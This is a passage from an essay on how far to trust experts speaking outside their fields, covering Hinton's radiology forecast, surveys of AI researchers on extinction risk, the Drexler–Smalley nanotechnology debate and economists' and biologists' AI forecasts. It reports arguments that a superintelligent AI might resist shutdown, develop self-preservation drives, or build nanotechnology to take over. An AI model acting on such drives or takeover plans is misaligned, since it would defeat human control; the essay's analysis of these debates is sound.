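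Software had also disappointed radiologists before. American regulators approved computer-aided reading of mammograms in 1998, after promising trials. In a later study of 43 community clinics, the seven that had adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

Even the part of the forecast about images required some knowledge of hospitals. Hinton was right about the direction of the technology. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026) credits him with foreseeing systems that match or exceed doctors on some tasks. But Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals. Patients and scanners differ between hospitals, which a radiologist might have considered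 sooner than a computer scientist.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't support his advice. If AI was only going to take over image analysis, hospitals would still have needed people for the rest of the job.

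Estimates of how many American radiologists use AI depend on what counts as use. About 30% used it in their routine work in 2025, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% used it at all, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* gives a figure of roughly half for use "in some capacity". One user, Andrew Moriarity, told Issue Number One that AI gives him more decisions to make every day, though he considers himself an optimist about it.

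The argument over whether AI can replace radiologists continues. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says it could replace a great many of them now. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, still pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so the number of radiologists is a poor measure of what the software can do.

Radiologists weren't reliable judges of AI in 2016 either. Kawthalkar, then a trainee, remembers that few people in the profession took it seriously. Matthew Callstrom, head of radiology at the Mayo Clinic, says in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), a New York Times article reposted by Wesleyan University, that his department never expected AI to replace radiologists. His staff has grown 55% since 2016, to 400 people, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize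 winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (2025). But Callstrom was recalling his opinion nine years later, when he knew the outcome. The list in *Prediction Machines* is better evidence because Gans and his co-authors published it before anyone knew.

People retell this story because Hinton was wrong, so it can't show how often experts go wrong outside their fields. It is still a reason to distrust the dates he predicts and his certainty about what AI will do to the wider world, but a much weaker reason to distrust him on what neural networks will be able to do.

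### When no field owns the question

Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction is much harder to check than his claim about radiology, which a listener could at least have asked a radiologist about. There is no equivalent expert on extinction from AI, because no established field covers the whole question and nobody has seen it happen. Machine learning researchers, security specialists, economists and philosophers each know part of the subject. AI safety researchers study it most directly, but their field is young and depends on the others.

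If everyone who answers a question is trespassing, Ballantyne's principle gives everyone a reason to be less confident, but not a reason to think the risk is small. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Both are far more certain than Hinton, so the principle counts against them more than against him. It doesn't determine what estimates they should adopt instead.

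The limits of experts' knowledge outside their own field don't mean they should keep quiet. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields should usually defer to specialists on a subject like vaccination, but that the coronavirus was different, and conduct that would be irresponsible in the first case might be obligatory in the second. AI risk resembles the early pandemic because it is new and the response to it affects many fields at once, though in 2020 there were at least epidemiologists to argue with. Even if experts have a duty to speak up about AI risk, that duty doesn't make their opinions more reliable.

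Without an established field, there is also no agreement on who counts as an expert, so anyone who surveys "the experts" has to decide whom to include. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers left out two conferences devoted to AI and ethics. Surveying a different group would probably have given a different result, as the next survey shows.

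### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much about catastrophic risk. Most of the 1,090 people he e-mailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He asked his respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

| Idea | At most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
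| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract gives a harsher picture than this. It states that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. But 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and an unstated number had heard of it and knew nothing more. Someone who quotes only the abstract would conclude that four in five AI experts had never come across the idea. (The abstract also gives 78% for a result that is 77% in the table, which doesn't matter.)

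Respondents could also know the idea without knowing its name. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% had at most heard of the term, at least some of those who agreed must have known little about the theory.

Field found that the people least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with safety ideas. For example, 41% of those who knew little about scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. He suggests that this scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

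His data can't show this, partly because the relationship is weak. He calls it strong in his conclusion, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The 15% figure would be about four of 26 people.

A few safety researchers may have produced much of the pattern. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which is eight people, because the percentages Field gives for people's jobs match whole numbers of people only if 86 of the 111 participants answered that question. Only seven of the eight seem to have rated the statements about risk, since their average ratings are all exact sevenths. These seven firmly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

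If the seven scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity made no difference to opinion among the other respondents, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.16 by a rough calculation. Most of the safety researchers also came from one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was a fellow, so they had probably read many of the same things.

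The causation could also run the other way, since people who find a subject implausible rarely read much about it. Those who know the most about astrology are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but nobody takes this as evidence for astrology. AI safety has far better arguments than astrology, but a correlation between knowledge and belief would look the same in both cases.

Field's survey also tested whether reading changes minds, by assigning each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the passages had any effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, split between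 the four passages, reached this part of the survey.

A sceptic could also argue that people may worry about AI because they don't understand how it works, since Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. This argument has the same flaw as Field's, and the difference was smaller. The University College London survey of AI researchers was nearly forty times as large as Field's. Karanam reports that 5.4% of its answers named the public's poor understanding of AI as the greatest worry, while 1.6% named the question of whether experts understand it.

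Field's results are more useful for judging a particular remark than for deciding who is right about AI risk. If a machine learning researcher says the danger is nonsense because we can always switch the system off, a listener can ask what they make of the argument that a capable system would try to prevent this. A researcher who has never heard the argument hasn't rejected it, so the remark should count for little on that point, however much the researcher knows about today's models. The same goes for someone who is sure current methods will lead to catastrophe but can't explain how models learn.

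## Dividing a question among experts: nanotechnology and economic growth

The forecaster could ask the chemist only about catalysts and take the rest of the ammonia forecast to other people. That way, nobody has to trespass in Ballantyne's sense. Where one part depends on another, she can ask for a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing assuming another is true. The chemist doesn't need an opinion about robots to say what would probably happen if laboratories could test a million materials a year.

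Suppose she asks three people and gets these invented answers:

| Question | Person asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI-run laboratories be able to test a million materials a year by 2030? | Robotics engineer | 50% |
| If so, will they find one by 2035 that makes ammonia at room temperature? | Catalyst chemist | 30% |
| If not, will they find one anyway? | Catalyst chemist | 10% |
| If they find one, will it be cheap enough for fertiliser? | Chemical engineer | 40% |

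The chance that they find a material is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%. Multiplying by the engineer's 40% gives 8% for the whole claim.

If she had forgotten to ask about cost, her estimate would have been 20%, which is far too high. Overlooking the chance that slower laboratories might also succeed would have given 6%, which is too low. She may also have missed other routes. Some soil bacteria use an enzyme to make ammonia at ordinary temperatures, and a biochemist might give AI-run laboratories a 5% chance of turning that enzyme into a cheap industrial catalyst. If that chance is independent of the first route, the total rises to nearly 13%. So a sceptic can reach a low number by listing every obstacle on one route, and an enthusiast can reach a high one by listing many routes and few obstacles, even if every expert they quote answered honestly.

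The forecaster has to include the "if" when she questions the expert. Suppose the chemist privately thinks the laboratories have only a 20% chance of testing a million materials a year. Asked simply whether they will find a catalyst that works, he would say 14% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%). If the forecaster took that as his answer to the second question, she would mistake his doubts about robots for doubts about chemistry.

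Dividing the question also shows her where she disagrees with the experts. Her first guess was 40%. Even if she were certain that the laboratories would test a million materials a year, these answers would give her only about 16%, so being more optimistic than the robotics engineer can't justify her guess. She would have to think that the chemist or the chemical engineer was wrong about their own subject, or that there is another route nobody has mentioned.

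### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's factory

The dispute over molecular machines is a strong case for dividing a question among experts. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined molecular assemblers, devices that would build things, including copies of themselves, by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Some people who worry about AI have since argued that a superintelligent system could design such machines and use them against humanity. Whether it could is a hybrid question, and chemists argued over the chemistry long before anyone worried much about the AI part.

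Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had first drawn Smalley into nanotechnology, but by 2001 he was writing that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a pro-assembler book). Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters in which the two men debated molecular assemblers.

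Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom taking part in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he thought they would be too fat to fit around the reaction site and too sticky to release what they held. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that build proteins) do precise chemistry without them, and his assemblers would likewise position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours.

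Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes but argued that it counted against assemblers. Enzymes work in water, he said, so an assembler that depended on them couldn't make steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water would need a chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would direct conveyors and positioning arms, and this machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably this way to make up "a very, very short list".

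Drexler wrote that Smalley's questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering", and he was partly right. Smalley had asked how an assembler would detect errors and replace damaged parts. Those are questions about machines, and a Nobel Prize for carbon molecules is little evidence of expertise in them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* similarly argues that Smalley's fingers objection applies to mechanosynthesis (building molecules by mechanically positioning their parts), not to self-replication. So when Smalley said "not possible", he claimed more than his reasons supported.

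But dividing the question doesn't save Drexler's argument either. His factory needed the reactions to work, so a well-founded "no" from chemists would have ruled it out. Smalley gave reasons to expect a short list of usable reactions, but he didn't show that the list was too short. Drexler pointed to calculations in his own book, and neither of them could point to an experiment.

In a June 2004 letter, included in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler complained that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but none who would endorse his core argument, that controlled synthesis needs water. If so, they were repeating a famous chemist's conclusions without his reasons. But Drexler was not a neutral source, and a chemist could easily doubt assemblers on other grounds. The experts never settled the question. GiveWell's *Risks from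 atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) notes that the technology received little explicit attention in academia, although related subjects such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

### What an experimentalist could say

In the 2020s the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, used "diamondoid bacteria" as an example of what such an AI could build. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined how far real research had got. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while supporters of assemblers use it for almost any very stiff material.

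The group that had tried hardest was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. All the publications they listed were theoretical. As a computational physicist who simulates things at this scale, titotal could read them critically and picked one to explain. It concerned a tool meant to carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bond the pair to the surface and pull away. But the pair is then stuck to both the tool and the surface, like a brick glued to both your hand and the wall. In the simulations, a tool tip containing germanium failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two tips that touched would also fuse together. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every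 time in a better simulation. titotal found that unlikely but didn't know enough about that kind of simulation to be sure.

Only one experimental group had joined the project. It was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, who had written a detailed criticism of the approach in 2004 and then agreed to test it. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. A sharp image requires a microscope tip that ends in the right arrangement of atoms. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is much harder, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a separate metal sample for repair and then back. The group switched to silicon, where it managed to flip a kind of mechanical switch with the tip, but it never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

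This is excellent testimony because Moriarty had done the work, remembered why it failed and explained it in terms another physicist could check. Hall would call him a database expert, since he knew something that theorists had no good way of working out. Anyone who wants to know whether human laboratories are close to building nanofactories should give his answer a lot of weight.

titotal also asked him whether Yudkowsky's scenario was plausible. Moriarty replied that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from it. Thirty-three years after IBM researchers first moved single atoms around with a microscope tip, he pointed out, nobody had used such a tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. That is a reply about the state of research in 2023. Nothing in his quoted answers deals with what a designer far more capable than any human could do, and his experience with diamond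 samples gives him no special knowledge of that.

titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. The discussion of AI in the post covered only about the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Within those limits, titotal expected faster calculations but little relief from slow jobs such as preparing samples or finding out why the last experiment failed. But Yudkowsky's claim was about an AI outside those limits.

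The physics may have advanced as well. In a May mailing-list post, *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, Clark (2026) announced a new paper that he thought had answered the sticky-fingers objection. One enthusiast's reading of a paper isn't much evidence, though it would be a good reason to ask Moriarty again. The longer history favours the sceptics. A July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), a web page by a reader whom Drexler's book once convinced, concludes that molecular technology has developed in a much wetter and messier way than Drexler imagined, though the writer still thinks the idea was worth pursuing.

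### Where the two sides actually disagreed

In the comments, a reader called kokotajlod complained that the post had missed the main issue, whether a million superintelligent AIs could do it within a few years. He then split that question into parts and estimated some of them, and titotal answered one part at a time.

| Part of the question | kokotajlod | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is physically possible | About 80% | 0–10% |
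| Some self-copying machine, of any material, could outdo ordinary life | 95%, and by a wide margin | Above 95%, but perhaps not by much |
| If one is possible, a galaxy of superintelligences could build it in a million years | Of course | Almost certain |
| A million superintelligences could build one on Earth in a few years | Roughly 50% | Probably not |
| What would slow them down most | Experimental data or computing power | Experiments |

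Most of the post is about diamondoid, which also has the largest numerical gap in the table, but it matters little to kokotajlod's argument. He gave only about 5% to a diamondoid nanofactory in particular. The gap that matters is in the fourth row, and it depends on how many experiments the work would need and how fast machines could run them. titotal thought human technicians would work at human speed, and that building an automated laboratory to replace them would itself take more than a few years. Kokotajlod thought a million superintelligences with a cooperative country behind them might build one in a year or two. He admitted that he had made up his 50% and suspected titotal's numbers had no better basis. They also disagreed about whether so many superintelligences would exist by 2030, or would cooperate if they did.

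Asking Moriarty more questions about diamond wouldn't resolve much of this. He might help with how long experiments take, but questions about automated laboratories should go to the people who build them, and nobody has experience with superintelligent designers.

### Whether one failed example should change a mind

Kokotajlod also denied that the problems with diamondoid said much about nanotechnology in general, arguing that Yudkowsky was an amateur making a first guess, and that someone in the nineteenth century who didn't know how to build an aeroplane could still have been right that people would one day fly. Jessica Wen, a commenter who had studied materials science, drew nearly the opposite lesson, saying she would be surprised if this were the only proposed AI threat that engineering obstacles made very unlikely. Her view also has some general support, because people normally choose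 good examples of their claims. If ten failed examples ought to lower our belief in a claim, one ought to lower it a little.

The likelihood ratio shows how much a failed example should lower a listener's confidence. Suppose she gives 50% to the general claim that a superintelligent AI could quickly invent some decisive technology. If the claim is false, the first example will certainly fail. If it is true, an amateur's first example might still fail 90% of the time, so hearing that it failed should lower her confidence only to 47%. Ten separate failures of this kind would lower it to 26%. But if the example was the best its supporters had, and would fail only half the time if the claim were true, one failure should lower her confidence from 50% to 33%.

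Yudkowsky presented his scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not just as an illustration, so kokotajlod's "very little evidence" is too dismissive. But titotal didn't show that the example fails, only that a small project, with less money than it wanted, had stalled at its first step. I would lower my confidence in the general claim by a few percentage points at most, and in the claim about diamondoid by a lot.

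Yudkowsky commented in November 2023 that he now mostly said "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build with diamond. The new term is a poor substitute, since every living cell is full of covalent bonds. In the discussion of a follow-up post, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, he explained that a material is as strong as its weakest link. Proteins contain strong bonds, but much weaker forces hold them in shape.

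Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that algae are already solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day, and they expect an intelligent designer to do much better than evolution, which can only make small changes that each help immediately. They accept that Drexler's and Freitas's particular designs might not work, but argue that a thousand failed designs don't matter if one succeeds. They write that nanotechnology "isn't critical" to their argument, and the takeover story in the book doesn't use it.

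The appeal to biology is good evidence that molecular machines can exist, which Smalley never denied, but weaker evidence for the kind Drexler proposed. Smalley had said that a water-based assembler would share the limits of living things and that a dry one would need new chemistry. Algae are an example only of the water-based kind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins already help to make harder things, such as bone and wood, so an AI could use them to build better tools, and use those to build still better ones. titotal had asked of a similar plan how a biological robot would stop two tool tips from sticking together, and no one has answered. Yudkowsky and Soares present the speed of this process as their best guess, reasoning that the problem is mostly one of thinking and that the testing wouldn't take very long. kokotajlod and titotal had already disagreed on that point.

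### What 69 economists expected from AI

The argument about AI and economic growth also divides into what AI systems will be able to do and how the economy will use them. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two by asking for conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts earned $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and only two of the 69 economists belonged to the group of famous economists.

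Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** it can do nearly all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

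An ability counted only if AI could match a person's cost and reliability, whether or not anyone was using it yet. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, close to the economists' 61%.

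Respondents then forecast the American economy twice over, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. These are the median forecasts for around 2050:

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, if rapid | Superforecasters, if rapid | AI specialists, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.6% | 54% |
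| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists expected big changes in AI and modest changes in growth. Many explained this by pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy. Even with AI that beats people at most tasks, they didn't expect growth beyond what America has seen before, though they were much less certain about this rapid scenario. The median economist's range for growth in it ran from 1% to 7% a year, with a one-in-five chance that growth would fall outside that range.

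### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total spread in the economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
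| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. But the economists' disagreements with one another were overwhelmingly about how AI would affect the economy and, by this measure, hardly at all about how capable AI would become.

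A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose two economists, one at 6.7% and the other at 20%, agree that growth will be 3.3% if progress is rapid (the median forecast for 2030) and 2.4% otherwise. Their overall forecasts would differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, whereas the middle half of the economists' actual forecasts ran from 2% to 3%.

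The contrast is probably less extreme than it looks in the table. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, so Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts in their analysis as disagreement about economics. The economists differed a lot on the speed of progress, with the middle half giving the slow scenario anywhere from 17% to 60%. Since they expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, this difference alone could separate two forecasts by a quarter of a percentage point. That is more than the rapid scenario contributes, but much less than the full spread.

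Karger and colleagues also note that two people can both imagine "rapid" progress and picture different machines. They think this mattered little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two economists who agree about AI up to then may expect very different AI in 2045, and their disagreement would appear in the table as one about the labour force. The finding is therefore fairly reliable for 2030 but less so for 2050.

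The finding suggests that an AI researcher's remark should change an economist's growth forecast only a little. If the researcher persuaded the economist to raise the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, the growth rates above imply that the economist's forecast for 2030 should rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. Something like this may have happened already. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than these respondents had, but its economic forecasts were hardly different. An AI researcher's testimony is evidence about which scenario is coming. To learn about that scenario's economic effects, a policymaker would do better to ask several economists, and should expect them to disagree.

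By the same reasoning, the economists' 14% and the AI specialists' 5.3% growth forecast are both testimony from outside their fields. The institute plans to compare the forecasts with what happens, and the results may eventually show which group forecast better outside its own field.

A third part of the question is which policies to support. The public's growth forecasts were close to the economists', yet 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Knowing how a policy would affect growth helps people decide whether to support it, but the decision also depends on their values, and economists have no special authority on those.

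### Parts that interact and parts that belong to nobody

Splitting a question can give the wrong answer when its parts share a cause. Suppose a project needs three steps to succeed, and three specialists each give their own step a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose each specialist reached 50% by reasoning that the step would succeed 90% of the time if AI became very capable and 10% of the time if it didn't, and that the two cases were equally likely. Then all three steps succeed 73% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second, so the project's chance of success is about 36%. Asking every specialist under the same assumption, as Karger and colleagues did with their scenarios, and combining the answers only afterwards avoids this error.

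The parts of a question can also interact in a way that weakens the experts' evidence. The economists relied on the decades that businesses took to reorganise themselves around electricity. AI that outperforms people at most office work could perhaps help with the reorganising, which electricity couldn't do. Whether the old delays would still apply is partly a question about AI, so even the economists' half of the problem is a hybrid question. They were probably still the best people to ask, but the history they relied on is less relevant to the rapid scenario than to the slow one.

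There are also parts of the question that no one studies. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, an early case for nanotechnology, observes that "Mechanical engineers don't design molecules" and that molecular scientists seldom design machines. It predicted that a new field would grow in the gap. A decade later, Drexler and Smalley were arguing across that gap, and each thought the other was avoiding the real subject. Existing fields are even further from covering what a superintelligent designer could do, and that gap may not close until such a designer exists.

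An expert on the neighbouring part of the question can still set the low end of the range. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* gives a rough guess of 1–2% for the chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 even without transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did). Suppose a listener accepts that and gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving in time to matter. If she thinks such AI would barely help and puts the chance of nanotechnology with it at 2%, her total is just under 2%. If she accepts kokotajlod's 50%, it is about 26%. Asking ten more chemists about diamond surfaces would hardly narrow that range, because almost all of it comes from uncertainty about how much transformative AI would help, which none of them has studied.

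## How accurate experts have been about AI in their own fields

Biologists and mathematicians have predicted what AI would do in their own fields. Some of those predictions can now be tested, while forecasts about a superintelligent designer cannot yet be. These experts were better qualified to comment than Hinton was on hospital staffing, since they at least knew the work that AI was supposed to do.

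### A virology test

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various abilities, and how much each ability would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

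Survey respondents also predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Their median answer was after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to run the comparison, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

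This was a hybrid question, about both virology and AI. Virologists can say how hard the test is for virologists, but how soon a language model will do well on it depends on how such models learn, which virologists don't study. The superforecasters did no better.

The result gives the ammonia forecaster some evidence for one of the rates she invented. More than half of the respondents in effect said "not by 2030" about a claim that was true. If experts reject true claims of this kind at least half the time, then a dismissal has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.5, even from an expert who rejects every false claim, and it should lower her estimate from 40% to no less than 25%. But one question can't establish a rate. The respondents who got it wrong probably did so for similar reasons, and most of them might have been right on a different test.

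### A laboratory trial

Biologists underestimated AI on the virology test but overestimated it on the next question to be resolved.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked without guidance on laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of that summer. The main measure was how many finished all three core tasks.

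Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. These are the median forecasts:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** (5 of 76) | **5.2%** (4 of 77) |

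The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The ranking of the groups is uncertain. Parry and colleagues tested whether the virologists differed from everyone else and got p-values of 0.18 for the internet-only forecast and 0.065 for the forecast with AI, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. For superforecasters against all the other experts, the p-values were 0.73 and 0.24. These tests compare averages, while the published figures are medians, so a few extreme answers could have hidden a real gap. Parry and colleagues also drew many random samples from their respondents, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of them. They call the order robust, which overstates a result that may have changed in almost a quarter of the samples.

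It is much clearer that the virologists were wrong than that they were worse than the others. Because so few participants finished, the trial is compatible, by a standard calculation, with true success rates of roughly 3% to 14% for the internet group and 2% to 13% for the AI group. Both of the virologists' medians are far above those ranges. The superforecasters' 8% is within range, and their 16% is slightly too high.

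The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating beginners. They expected 30% of novices to finish using only the internet, more than four times the actual share. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how long it took them to learn, or perhaps the virologists pictured novices with more help than the trial allowed. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the virologists may have made the better guess about AI's relative effect.

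That range extends above 2, so the trial doesn't rule out the doubling the superforecasters predicted either. But it contradicts the expectation that about a quarter of novices with AI would finish.

AI did help with parts of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. On one task, among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group. A complete summary of the results would include both the AI group's greater progress and the lack of a significant difference in how often the two groups finished.

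Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems, using models from about the same period as the trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Only 57 people took part, but the gap was large. The models often did better alone than the novices using them. AI of that generation therefore helped beginners a great deal with computer-based problems, but the evidence that it helped them at the bench is much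 weaker.

### What the trial did to forecasts of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The surprising trial result changed the overall estimate only slightly, which is reasonable for a hybrid question because an outbreak also depends on many things the trial didn't measure.

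The 0.3% is harder to reconcile with the earlier study. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey had also put the yearly risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done so by the second survey, so the earlier conditional forecast implied an answer near 1.5%. But the two surveys had different panels and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and some forecasters may not have heard about the virology result.

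Experts who thought this milestone was years away may also have pictured AI that was far more capable in every respect. AI then passed the test in 2025, before it had improved that much in other respects. Conditional forecasts, like those in the 2026 economics survey, can mislead when the condition comes true in a way the expert didn't picture.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that the best models solved less than 2% of them. The paper also quoted two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who had looked at some of the research-level problems. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that,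 without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term was to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said he had no idea how to solve the ones he saw.

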